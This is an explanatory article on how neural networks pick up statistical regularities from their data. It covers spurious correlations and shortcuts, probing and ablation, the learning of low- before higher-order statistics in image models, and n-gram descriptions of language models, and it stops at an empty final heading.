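# Describing the Statistical Regularities a Neural Network Learns from Its Data

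## What it means to write down what a network has learned from its data

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. A training algorithm sets the weights by running examples through the network, measuring how wrong the outputs are, and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce the error, many thousands of times. For an image classifier, the examples are photographs with labels such as "cow" or "camel". For a language model, they are stretches of text, and the right output at each point is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The network learns the facts it needs from these examples, without anyone programming them in, and the facts end up spread across the weights in a form that people cannot read directly.

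Much of what a network learns from its data is statistical. Any dataset is drawn from an input distribution, the probabilities with which the possible inputs occur, and researchers know this distribution only through samples. A regularity is any statistical fact about the distribution that a network could use, such as the frequency of a word or the tendency of two things to appear in the same picture. The Alignment Research Center, a research organisation, uses "empirical regularity" for a fact about the data that an explanation of a network must take as given. To write a regularity down is to state it as an explicit object, such as a table of counts, an average, a geometric shape or a rule. This is useful because people can check an explicit statement against new data before the network processes that data.

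### Cows, camels and their backgrounds

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) presents a common example as a thought experiment. Most pictures of cows come from green pastures and most pictures of camels from deserts, so a network can keep its training error low by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. Real image classifiers do something similar. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) reports that they have failed to recognise cows on a beach and have labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

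Suppose a data set has 500 cow photographs, 475 showing grass and 25 showing sand, and 500 camel photographs, 475 showing sand and 25 showing grass. A classifier that uses only the background, answering "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand, gets 950 of the 1,000 right. If cow and grass are coded as +1 and camel and sand as −1, both variables have mean 0 and variance 1, so the correlation between animal and background is the average of their product, (950 − 50) / 1,000 = 0.9. Whenever a data set has equal numbers of each animal and equal numbers of each background, the accuracy of this background rule is (1 + correlation) / 2.

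| Photographs | Cows on grass | Camels on sand | Correlation | Accuracy of the background rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 475 of 500 | 475 of 500 | 0.9 | 95% |
| Balanced data | 250 of 500 | 250 of 500 | 0 | 50% |
| Reversed data | 25 of 500 | 25 of 500 | −0.9 | 5% |

The change from the first row to either of the others is a distribution shift, a difference between the distribution a model was trained on and the one it is later used on. Many shifts don't lower a given rule's accuracy. If the new set had 900 cows and 100 camels, with each animal on its usual background at the same rate as before, the background rule would still score 95%.

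Ordinary testing does not reveal the problem. Geirhos and colleagues describe the usual practice of splitting one collection of data at random into a training set and a test set, so that both come from the same distribution. The test photographs then have the same backgrounds in the same proportions as the training photographs, so a rule based on the background still does well on the test.

A classifier can learn to rely on the background even when nothing goes wrong in training. Suppose, in a variation on the example, that poor light makes the animal's shape a reliable guide in only 90% of the photographs, and that the errors are unrelated to the background. When shape and background disagree, the odds are 19 to 9 that the background is right, so the most accurate classifier possible on this distribution follows the background every time. One reason networks learn such rules, according to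 the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), is that the features people care about are sometimes noisier than the ones they don't.

### Four questions about a regularity

"Grass goes with cows" is a claim about photographs. To get from there to a claim about a network, and then to a forecast of failure, takes four questions:

1. Does the regularity hold in the data?
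2. Can it be recovered from the network, that is, is it decodable?
3. Does the network's output depend on it, that is, is it used?
4. Does it survive the change of distribution?

The first can be settled by counting. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, defines an attribute and a label as correlated when knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label. Here the probability of a cow is 0.5 overall and 0.95 given grass. A large dataset contains many such correlations, and the trained model may rely on only some of them.

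Decodability concerns the network's internal activations, the list of numbers each layer computes as it processes a photograph. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property from these activations. The most common type is linear. It multiplies the activations h by a matrix of learned weights W, adds a constant b, and turns the result into a prediction. To test whether the background can be decoded, researchers would record h for each of the 1,000 photographs, train the probe on the labels "grass" and "sand", and test it on photographs it has not seen.

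A probe can score high on a property that the network hasn't recorded. If the network recorded the animal perfectly but not the background, the probe could still reach 95% on "grass" by reading "cow". Balanced photographs would expose this, because the probe's accuracy on them would drop to 50%. A sufficiently flexible probe can also fit noise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends a control task: train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract that accuracy from its accuracy on the real property. A probe that scores 95% on the background and 55% on random labels has found something in the activations, but 95% is poor evidence if the probe scores 90% on random labels. A linear probe can also miss information that is present, because the information may be in a form that no linear rule recovers, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation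 Hypothesis* (2026) points out. Some researchers therefore measure how easily a probe learns a feature, called its extractability, instead of asking only whether the feature is there.

Use is a matter for experiment. The simplest intervention is on the input: paste the cow onto sand and see whether the answer changes. Others are on the network. Ablation means removing a component to see what changes, in practice by replacing its activations with zeros or with their average over many inputs while the rest of the computation runs as normal. If M is a score such as the network's preference for "cow" over "camel", the effect of component S on input x is

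effect = M(output on x) − M(output on x with S replaced).

When the replacement values come from a run on a different input, the procedure is called activation patching. Amnesic probing is more selective and takes out only what a probe has found. Where w is the direction in the activations that the probe reads, the experimenter replaces h with

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w,

which leaves nothing along w, and then checks whether the network does worse at its task. If it does, the network needed the missing information, provided the operation did not damage anything else. An unchanged result tells less. Barez and colleagues point out that the same information may survive in a redundant copy, or reach the output by another route.

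Probes can succeed on activations that don't affect a network's answer and do poorly on activations that do. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and processes them together, after training it to count black squares and rectangles. In the final layers, a probe could read the count from the patch of a single object with more than 90% accuracy, yet replacing that patch's activations with those from an image with a different count didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, but transplanting one object's activations from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2. Huang and Chang suggest that by the last layers the network has already moved the count to the place from which it answers, though they call this explanation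 preliminary. They tested only one network on very artificial pictures, but one clear case is enough to show that a network doesn't necessarily use what a probe can read. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for the language model Qwen3 14B. Probes recovered a concept's parent category reasonably well, but the directions they found had only a weak effect on the words the model predicted. Two Llama models scored relatively well on both measures.

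The fourth question can only be answered for a specified shift in the data. For example, the regularity "grass goes with cows" still holds at another farm in the same county, but not at the beach.

A regularity predicts failure only when the network uses it and it no longer holds in new data. If the background is decodable but unused, reversing the backgrounds does not change the output. If the network uses the background and the new photographs come from the same pastures and deserts, the rule is still right 95% of the time. When the link between background and animal breaks, the drop in accuracy depends on how much the network relies on the background. Suppose a network goes by shape, always correctly, on a random 80% of photographs, and by background on the rest. It scores 99% on data like its training data, 90% on balanced data and 81% on reversed data, and the other two figures can't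 be predicted from the 99% alone. Networks also fail for unrelated reasons, such as a smeared lens, which can spoil any cue.

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, give a real example of the dangerous combination under unusually clean conditions. Their model predicted how often one optimisation algorithm would beat another on a given mathematical problem, using features of the problem's function values. They then stretched those values at random while keeping their order. Both algorithms use only comparisons of which value is lower, so their behaviour and the correct prediction did not change. But the model's R², the share of the variation in the target that its predictions account for, dropped from 0.85 to 0.23. A second model, restricted to features that the stretching cannot alter, scored 0.45 both before and after. Part of the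 first model's original score had therefore come from information that the algorithms do not use.

### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

A spurious correlation is a correlation between a feature and the label that holds in training but can change while the task stays the same. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) give a formal version in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*. Split the input x into two parts, x = (x_c, x_s), and compare how each is distributed, given the label y, in training and at test time:

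P_train(x_c | y) = P_test(x_c | y)

P_train(x_s | y) ≠ P_test(x_s | y)

The stable part x_c is called the core feature, and the changeable part x_s is called the spurious feature. A cow has the same shape wherever it stands, so shape is core. Background is spurious because the probability of grass given a cow is 0.95 in the training photographs but 0.05 in the reversed ones. The Waterbirds dataset has the same structure, since the background, water or land, is correlated with the bird's type.

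Tanaka and colleagues instead call a feature spurious if it carries information about the target that the core feature lacks during training, but carries no such information once the model is in use. The two definitions can give different results for the same photographs. If shape always settles which animal is in the picture, background adds no information even in training, so the second definition does not count it as spurious. In the poorly lit version, where shape is right only 90% of the time, background does count as spurious, at least when the later data are balanced.

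Under either definition, the training photographs alone are not enough to identify which part is spurious; that also requires a second distribution and a decision about the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* makes the point about the task using birds, but it applies here too. Someone who wanted to sort the pictures by habitat would treat the background as relevant and the animal as the distraction. The survey also separates two kinds of correlation, either of which can mislead a network. Some exist in the world, such as cows spending more time on grass than camels do. Others are created by careless data collection, as when one photographer's signature appears on all the cow pictures and none of the camel ones.

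Statisticians, by contrast, call a correlation spurious when neither quantity causes the other, and some correlations of this kind are dependable. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and the brightness of the night. Both follow the phase of the moon and neither causes the other, but a model that predicted tides from brightness might do fairly well, and would continue to. Bell and Wang read 287 machine-learning papers and found the causal meaning in only 12 of them. The most common meaning, in 126, was that a spurious correlation fails to generalise to new data, though the papers seldom specified which new data. That omission matters more than the choice of word, because the fourth question cannot be answered unless the shift is named.

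A shortcut is a learned rule that relies on a spurious correlation. A dataset can contain many spurious correlations without a particular network relying on them. Researchers have not agreed on a single formal definition of a shortcut, as Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) note in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as rules that do well on test data from the training distribution and fail on data from a different one. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, define a shortcut as a rule that agrees with the intended one on every training input but has a shorter description. Their example is the task of recognising strings made of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s. If training covers only strings of up to four digits, the rule "accept 01 and 0011, reject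 everything else" makes no mistakes in training and can be shorter than the general rule, but it wrongly rejects 000111.

The cow classifier's background rule is a shortcut in the sense of Geirhos and colleagues, because it gets 95% on familiar data but fails on reversed data. It also gets 50 of the 1,000 training photographs wrong, so it doesn't meet Yang and colleagues' definition of a shortcut, and their proofs about shortcuts don't apply to it.

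## Pixel averages and covariances in image classifiers

Grass and sand are things a person can name. A regularity can also be a fact about raw pixel values, which researchers can write down as a list of averages. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, giving the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel. Call the numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let E stand for the average over all photographs of one class. The moments of the class are then averages of products of these numbers:

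- first order, the mean: μᵢ = E[xᵢ]
- second order: E[xᵢxⱼ], from which the covariance follows as Cᵢⱼ = E[xᵢxⱼ] − μᵢμⱼ
- third order: E[xᵢxⱼxₖ], and so on upwards

The covariance of two pixels is positive if they tend to be bright together and negative if one tends to be bright when the other is dark. "Higher-order statistics" involve products of three or more values. The complete list of moments determines the distribution of the images exactly, but the number of moments grows quickly with their order. These small photographs have 3,072 means, about 4.7 million distinct covariances and about 4.8 billion distinct third-order moments.

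Two classes can have the same means and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose that an image has only two pixels, each dark (0) or bright (1). In class A the pixels always match, with half the images (0, 0) and half (1, 1). In class B they always differ. Each pixel is bright half the time in both classes, so every mean is 0.5. But E[x₁x₂] is 0.5 in class A and 0 in class B, which makes the covariance 0.25 in A and −0.25 in B. The sign of (x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5) classifies every image correctly. With three pixels, two classes can have the same means and the same covariances. If one class has all the images with an even number of bright pixels and the other has all those with an odd number, the classes differ only at third order.

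In real photographs, neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness because they tend to belong to the same object. In *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, the philosophers Batterman and Woodward (2025) argue that these pairwise correlations help divide a scene into objects, but that telling a cat from a dog requires correlations among more than two pixels.

### Low-order statistics first

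The distributional simplicity bias is the hypothesis that a network in training relies first on the means of the classes, then on their covariances, and only later on higher-order statistics. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023) proposed it in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual training algorithm). They first worked it out for a single artificial neuron, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and so separates two classes with a straight boundary. In their example, each class fills a rectangle in a plane.

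During training, the weights first turn towards m = μ₊ − μ₋, the difference between the two class means, and then towards C⁻¹m, where C is the covariance within the classes. The second direction is Fisher's linear discriminant, which gives less weight to directions in which members of the same class vary a lot. Finally, fourth-order statistics push the boundary towards the one that makes no mistakes. The neuron's boundary stays straight throughout, but its angle comes to depend on more of the data's statistics.

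Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, give a general reason to expect this order. If L(x) is the network's error on image x, expanding it around the mean image gives

E[L(x)] = L(μ) + ½ Σᵢⱼ (∂²L/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ) Cᵢⱼ + third-order terms + …

The terms of order n are divided by n!, which is 2 at second order, 6 at third and 24 at fourth. As long as an untrained network's derivatives are well behaved, the low-order terms dominate, so the network can reduce its loss most by adjusting to them. As training changes the derivatives, the higher-order terms grow. Belrose and colleagues offer this explanation as an intuition, not a proof.

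To test the hypothesis on full-sized networks, Refinetti and colleagues made simplified copies of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. They trained a ResNet18 on the real photographs and on each copy, from the same starting weights each time, and tested every trained network on real photographs.

| Copy of CIFAR-10 | Statistics it preserves | Training steps for which accuracy matched training on real photographs |
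|---|---|---|
| Random images from one Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution per class | Mean and covariance of each class | About 50 |
| Images from ten generative networks, one per class | Some higher-order statistics as well | About 1,000 |
| Images from a large diffusion model | More of the higher-order statistics | About 2,000 |

For its first 50 training steps, the network did as well as it would have if the photographs had contained only means and covariances. Refinetti and colleagues saw the same ordering in four other architectures, including a vision transformer. They also saw it in a ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, so random starting weights are not the only cause.

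The evidence that networks learn covariances before higher-order statistics is stronger than the evidence that they then learn the third order, the fourth order and so on in strict sequence. No distribution exists whose statistics match the data up to third order and vanish at all higher orders, as they do for a Gaussian, so Refinetti and colleagues had to use image generators, which reproduce an uncontrolled mixture of higher orders. Two networks can also be equally accurate without classifying the same photographs correctly.

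### Testing a network on images with chosen statistics

Belrose and colleagues reversed the experiment, training networks on real images and periodically testing them on synthetic ones. A network that relies only on means and covariances should still correctly label an image that shares only those statistics with its class, and it should change its answer when an image is given the means and covariances of another class.

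For the test with everything else removed, Belrose and colleagues used maximum-entropy images. Entropy measures how unpredictable a distribution is. Among distributions with a given mean and covariance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy and so adds the least further structure. Gaussian samples can include impossible values, darker than black or brighter than white, so they also built sets of images that stay within the valid range. They adjusted the pixels by optimisation until the statistics matched the class, while keeping the estimated entropy as high as possible. For first-order images, they drew each pixel independently from the values it takes in the class. In the two-pixel example, this would produce all four possible images equally often for both classes, so a classifier could not tell the classes apart. Images that match only the mean and covariance are still recognisable for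 the handwritten digits of MNIST, but for CIFAR-10 they look nothing like airplanes or cats.

The other test uses optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another while moving each sample as little as possible on average. For one pixel with standard deviation σ_A in class A and σ_B in class B, the rule is

T(x) = μ_B + (σ_B / σ_A)(x − μ_A)

Suppose the pixel has mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.1 in airplane pictures, and mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.2 in frog pictures. An airplane with the value 0.5 there gets the value 0.6 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.8, which is one standard deviation above the mean in both cases. For whole images, a matrix computed from the two covariances takes the place of σ_B / σ_A:

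T(x) = μ_B + M(x − μ_A), with M = C_A^(−1/2) (C_A^(1/2) C_B C_A^(1/2))^(1/2) C_A^(−1/2)

As a group, the edited airplane images have the same mean and covariance as the frog images. A milder version of the edit changes only the distribution of each individual pixel. When Belrose and colleagues used it to edit a photograph of a Pekinese toward goldfish, the fur turned reddish, but the animal was still plainly a dog.

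They trained two modern architectures, ConvNeXt V2 and Swin Transformer V2, in several sizes for 65,536 steps of 128 images each. They checked the results with a third architecture and a different optimiser. The datasets were CIFAR-10, MNIST, Fashion MNIST (clothing), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and a new set of 200,000 larger photographs.

On CIFAR-10, an answer counted as correct if it named the class whose statistics the edited image had received. Guessing would score 10%, and a network that ignored the edit would score well below that. Every model scored well above 10% at some point in training, and ConvNeXt reached more than 40% after 1,024 steps. Changing these statistics therefore changes many of the answers, which is the test for whether a network uses them. The 40% figure doesn't measure the share of the network's decisions that rest on means and covariances, because a network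 at this stage also mislabels many real photographs.

Accuracy on the maximum-entropy images rose and then fell during training. It peaked earlier and lower on images with independent pixels than on images that also matched the covariances. Early on, some models were more accurate on independent-pixel images than on real ones. By the end, accuracy on the synthetic images was often below 10%. Model size made little difference. Language models learn in a similar order, with word-sequence counts in place of moments.

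The pattern depended on the dataset. MNIST and Fashion MNIST showed little decline, probably because their first two moments are enough to produce realistic images. On SVHN, no model ever did better than chance on first-order images. Belrose and colleagues suggest that the house numbers vary so much in colour, font and background that pixel averages carry little information about the digit.

Despite the late decline, a finished network that mislabels Gaussian images may still need the means and covariances of real photographs, along with structure that the Gaussian images lack. The transport test is more informative because the edited images keep much of their original detail. When a network stops labeling these images according to their altered statistics, the original detail has come to affect its labels more than those statistics do.

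### Models that learn to remove noise

The bias also appears in models trained without labels. A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. It learns to do this by predicting the noise added to real images. Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models, from easy to hard*, trained one on grey-scale CIFAR-10 photographs. For about the first 1,000 training steps, it removed noise equally well from real photographs and from Gaussian images with the same mean and covariance. After that, it did better on the real photographs. They found the same sequence with CelebA, a collection of face images.

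Bardone and colleagues analyzed inputs with d values and two hidden directions, u and v. The data vary more along u than along other directions, which shows in the covariance. Along v the variance is ordinary but the distribution is not Gaussian, which shows only in fourth-order statistics. They proved that a one-neuron model finds u after a number of examples roughly proportional to d, but needs at least about d³ to find v. With d = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 100 examples for u and a million for v. But if the two signals are positively correlated and the starting weights point the right way, roughly d examples are enough to find both.

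Real networks learn higher-order structure much sooner than the d³ result suggests. Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) offer an explanation in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*. Any image is a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). If an image's statistics are the same at every position, the amplitudes determine the pairwise correlations, and the phases add the higher-order ones, including edges. Ricci and colleagues trained a small network to tell patches of cotton from patches of lace, then tested it on patches whose phases they had swapped between the classes. At first the swap made no difference, so the network was using amplitudes. Later its performance on the swapped patches got worse.

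They then set all amplitudes to the same value, so that only the phases carried information, and learning started much later. In another version, they gave both classes the natural amplitudes of one of them. Cotton and lace still differed only in their phases, but the network learned considerably faster than with flat amplitudes. The covariance of natural images can therefore speed up the learning of higher-order structure even when it carries no information about the label.

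### Simple patterns or frequent ones

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Position* that networks may instead just learn the patterns that occur most often in their training data, and that these patterns may be simple because of nature or the way people collect data. In that case, the order of learning would reflect the properties of photographs more than those of networks.

Studies that hold frequency constant count against the strong form of this objection. In the theory of Bardone and colleagues, every example contains both signals, yet the number of examples needed to learn each still differs by a factor of about d². Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small network to report two equally common facts about a string of 32 zeros and ones. The easy fact was the value of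 one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd, a four-pixel version of the even-and-odd example above. The network learned the easy fact almost at once and the hard one much later. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes a case with one simple feature and 249 complex ones, all perfectly predictive. Scrambling the complex features left the network's score perfect, while scrambling the simple one reduced it to chance.

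In a further experiment, Lampinen and colleagues varied how often features appeared. Some were present in 50% of the examples and others, equally difficult, in only 10%. The rarer features accounted for less of the variation in the network's last hidden layer. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the network learns common features earlier because they in effect receive more training updates.

Neither kind of experiment settles how much each factor contributes in natural photographs. It is also unclear what it would mean for a covariance to be frequent, since every image in the class contributes to it. Barez and colleagues write that the strongest evidence on how data shape a model would come from controlled changes to the training data, which researchers seldom make at realistic scale because of the cost.

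### Whether low-order statistics are the ones that fail

Some evidence connects surface statistics with failure. Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, filtered the waves that make up images, which changed the statistics but left the objects recognisable. Networks trained on one version showed a generalisation gap of up to 28% across the others. But deleting a wave removes its phase as well as its amplitude, so covariances alone may not explain the gap. *Learning Robust Representations by Projecting Superficial Statistics Out* (2019) adapted these filters to deliberately create a spurious correlation. In training, the digits 0 to 4 had one surface pattern and 5 to 9 had another, while the test digits had a third. In the hardest version, a method designed to discard such patterns had a clear advantage.

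There is no general reason to expect low-order statistics to be the spurious ones. A statistic's order is the number of values it multiplies together, whereas a feature is spurious because its relation to the label changes. A photographer's signature that appears in a different corner of each cow picture hardly affects the pixel averages, but it is as spurious as the grass. Ripe and unripe tomatoes differ in average colour, and under steady lighting that difference is dependable. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They treat learning as data compression, in which a complex feature is worth learning only if it improves predictions enough to offset its longer description. More training data can lead a network to replace a simple shortcut with a better complex feature, but it can also make an unreliable complex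 cue worth learning.

The experiments with moments don't show which statistics will fail when the data change, because they don't test a shift such as from cows in pastures to cows on beaches. Their synthetic images are unlike photographs, and the strongest effects occur early in training, long before anyone would use the network. Losing sensitivity to low-order statistics doesn't make a classifier safe. The green of a pasture affects the pixel averages, while the texture of the grass affects higher-order statistics, so a network could switch from relying on color to relying on texture during training and still mistake an empty field for a cow.

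## Word-sequence counts in language models

For text, the counterpart of a list of pixel averages is a table of counts. An n-gram table records how often each sequence of n tokens occurs in a body of text. Single tokens are unigrams, pairs are bigrams and triples are trigrams. Suppose a small collection of children's stories contains 1,000 words, of which 55 are "sat", and its bigram table includes these two rows:

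| Current word | Next word "sat" | Next word "ran" | Next word "slept" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 45 | 15 | 0 | 60 |
| dog | 10 | 24 | 6 | 40 |

The probability of a next word is its count divided by the row total, so "sat" has probability 45/60 = 0.75 after "cat" and 10/40 = 0.25 after "dog". In a large collection of text, the same calculation would give "Obama" a high probability after "Barack".

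This table gives "slept" no chance at all after "cat", although cats do sleep, and it has no row for "goat". A common remedy, known as stupid backoff, drops the earliest word of the context, looks again, and multiplies the result by 0.4 as a penalty. Where C is a count, w the next word and h the context, Magnusson, Smith and Koh (2026), in *The COUNT*, write the score as

- S(w | h) = C(h, w) / C(h), if w has followed h in the text
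- S(w | h) = 0.4 × S(w | h without its first word), if it has not

With no context left, the score is the word's overall frequency. If "sleepy cat" never occurs in the stories, "sat" scores 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 after that phrase. After "goat", "sat" scores 0.4 × 0.055 = 0.022. The scores no longer add up to one, but they still rank the candidate words.

### Rules that skip words

Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, tested how well counts like these describe the predictions of a trained language model. Exact matches run out quickly. The models had a vocabulary of 32,678 tokens, which allows about 35 trillion different triples, and one of the two training sets, TinyStories, contained only 480 million tokens of simple stories written by GPT-4. Nguyen therefore used looser rules, which keep each token of the context, drop it, or replace it with a wildcard. For the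 context "the tired dog", three of the rules are:

| Rule | Sequence counted in the training text |
|---|---|
| Keep everything | "the tired dog" + next word |
| Drop "tired" | "the dog" + next word |
| Wildcard for "tired" | "the" + any one word + "dog" + next word |

Each rule divides the count for a particular next word by the count for all next words, as before. The wildcard rule combines the counts for "the brown dog" and "the furry dog", so it can predict the word after "the tired dog" even if that phrase never appears in the stories. Six tokens of context allow 233 distinct rules, and seven allow several hundred.

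For every prediction, Nguyen compared the model's probabilities with those of all the rules and picked the closest rule. One measure of closeness is the largest gap on any single word. Suppose the model gives "slept" 0.6, "ran" 0.3 and "barked" 0.1. A rule that gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 has a largest gap of 0.1, and a rule that gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 has a largest gap of 0.4. The first rule is closer, and because it ranks "slept" highest, as the model does, this prediction counts as an agreement.

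The results below are for a 160-million-parameter model tested on 100 unseen stories and a 1.4-billion-parameter model tested on unseen Wikipedia text, with up to seven tokens of context.

| Rules to choose from | Agreement on TinyStories | Agreement on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Keep, drop or wildcard | 79% | 68% |
| Keep or drop | 71% | 59% |
| Most recent tokens, any number up to seven | 65% | 53% |
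| Backoff to the longest recent sequence seen in training | 57% | 44% |

Only the method in the last row could be used to forecast the model's answer, because it chooses the rule in advance. The other methods choose the rule after the model has answered, so a longer list of rules is more likely to contain a match. If the list had one rule for every word in the vocabulary, each predicting its own word with certainty, agreement would be 100% whatever the model answered.

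Nguyen raises this objection and answers it with a second measure, half the sum of all the gaps. On TinyStories its average was 0.47 for backoff and 0.27 for the full set of rules, so the larger set also comes closer to the model's whole distribution. This is a fair answer to the objection that the result is trivial, but it doesn't help predict from the training text which rule will apply to the next sentence. Nguyen calls the rules descriptions, not explanations. Biderman and colleagues make the same complaint about AI research in general, saying that researchers describe finished models in detail but seldom predict what a model will do.

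It is somewhat easier to tell when some n-gram rule will fit. Nguyen trained five models on the same stories in different orders. When the five models made similar predictions for a context, a simple n-gram rule usually came close to those predictions, even if the context was rare in the training text.

### Where the rules and the model disagree

Some of the disagreements in the remaining 21% and 32% are mistakes by the model. In one story about a girl who loved to climb, the model predicted "would" after "She", while the best rule correctly gave "climb", the first token of "climbed". Other predictions vary from one training run to the next, and Nguyen suggests treating those as noise.

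The text the model is reading is another source of counts. A character's name may appear once in the training data and ten times in the current story, and a table of training counts leaves out those ten uses. In *In-Context Language Learning*, Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave transformers strings from randomly generated artificial languages that had not appeared in training. The models' predictions came close to those from smoothed n-gram counts over the strings they were given. Akyürek and colleagues traced this ability to "n-gram heads", parts of the attention mechanism that find earlier occurrences of the current sequence and collect what came next. Building such heads into 340-million-parameter models by hand reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by up to 6.7% on ordinary text.

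Some of the remaining gap presumably depends on meaning. Nguyen accepts that answering a request for a thirty-line rhyming poem takes more than matching tokens, and speculates that similar rules might work on categories of words. The agreement figures don't show how much of the gap each cause accounts for. They also barely change as the model improves. When Nguyen increased the model from 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters on TinyStories, its accuracy on the true next token rose from 63% to 67%, while agreement with the best rule stayed at about 78% or 79%, depending on the measure.

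### From single words to longer sequences

During training, language models show a version of the distributional simplicity bias found in image classifiers. The predictions of Nguyen's TinyStories model at first moved closer to rules of every length. Later they moved away from rules using four tokens or fewer but kept approaching those using six or seven.

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) provides the broadest evidence. It covers 1,418 checkpoints saved during the training of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, each trained on one of two datasets. The models included transformers as well as Mamba and RWKV, which process text by updating a running state. As each model trained, its word probabilities correlated most strongly first with unigram frequency, then with bigram probability,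 and so on up to sequences of five words. The larger models' probabilities moved further away from those based on short sequences.

Michaelov and colleagues then predicted each model's log-probabilities from a word's frequency, its five-word n-gram probability, and its similarity in meaning to the context. These three quantities explained up to 98% of the variance. That peak comes early in training, when the models depend most on word frequency and still perform poorly on most tasks. The share explained then falls, most of all in the largest models, but after the first steps of training it never drops below half. The Mamba and RWKV models had at most 169 million parameters, so the evidence on large models comes only from transformers.

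Statistics can also be ranked by how many words act jointly, wherever they appear in the text, as Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) did in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*. This ranking is closer to the order of a moment, as in the three-pixel example, where no two pixels reveal the class but all three together do. To limit the order, they used simplified transformers in which n layers can capture interactions among at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 words. Models with two, four and six layers, which have limits of 3, 9 and 33 words, rewrote TinyStories by repeatedly masking a word and filling it in again. The model with the three-word limit produced passages such as "very hungry lion the with not could play the ball".

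Rende and colleagues trained an ordinary transformer to fill in missing words in the real stories and tested it on these copies. Its error on the three-word copy barely changed after 10,000 training steps, and its error on the nine-word copy levelled off after about 30,000. Its error on the 33-word copy was still falling at 100,000 steps. A small model trained to predict the next token showed the same order. They acknowledge that the rewriting may have left traces of the original stories in the copies.

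One explanation for the order is that a model that has fully learned the short statistics gets little guidance towards the longer ones. A model that uses only the current word and gives "sat" a probability of 0.75 after "cat" will be too low in some longer contexts and too high in others. These errors cancel on average, so no adjustment based on the current word alone can reduce them. Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, proved a version of this for a simplified two-layer transformer that must infer new n-gram probabilities from each sequence. At the solutions that use shorter n-grams, the gradient, which the training algorithm uses to adjust the weights, shrinks towards zero as the input sequences lengthen and the weights grow. In their experiments, the loss stayed at the level of each shorter n-gram predictor for a while before dropping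 to the next. Training on natural text is often smoother, and in Rende and colleagues' experiments the next-token model's overall loss fell without such plateaus.

The amount of text also limits how long a context a model can use. Correlations between tokens weaken with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−β), while the sampling noise in a text of P tokens shrinks as P^(−1/2). A correlation is detectable only when it rises above the noise, so the longest useful context grows as P^(1/(2β)). If β were 1, doubling that context would take four times as much text. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) combined this result with γ, the exponent for how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the context lengthens, to predict that the part of the loss that more data can remove would fall as P^(−γ/(2β)).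 Transformers trained on TinyStories and Wikipedia articles followed the prediction closely. Unlike Nguyen's agreement figures, this is a forecast, but it still depends partly on trained networks, which they used to estimate γ because raw counts are too sparse for long contexts.

### Detecting overfitting from short contexts

A model overfits when it continues to improve on its training text while getting worse on new text. The usual check requires held-out data, which the model never trains on. Nguyen found a substitute by training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on TinyStories ten times over, until it overfitted, and measuring its error when it could see only the last few tokens:

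pₙ(next token | context) = p(next token | last n tokens of the context)

When the model could see only two to seven tokens, its error on the training stories eventually rose, closely following its error on unseen stories. With the full context, its error on the training stories continued to fall. Nguyen interprets this as a sign that the model was memorising whole passages at the expense of statistics about short sequences, which are the part of its knowledge that carries over to new stories. Training can therefore be stopped when the model's error on short pieces of its own training text begins to rise. This method needs no held-out data or count table, but the demonstration covers only one deliberately overtrained model on very simple text.

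### Whether the network contains a table

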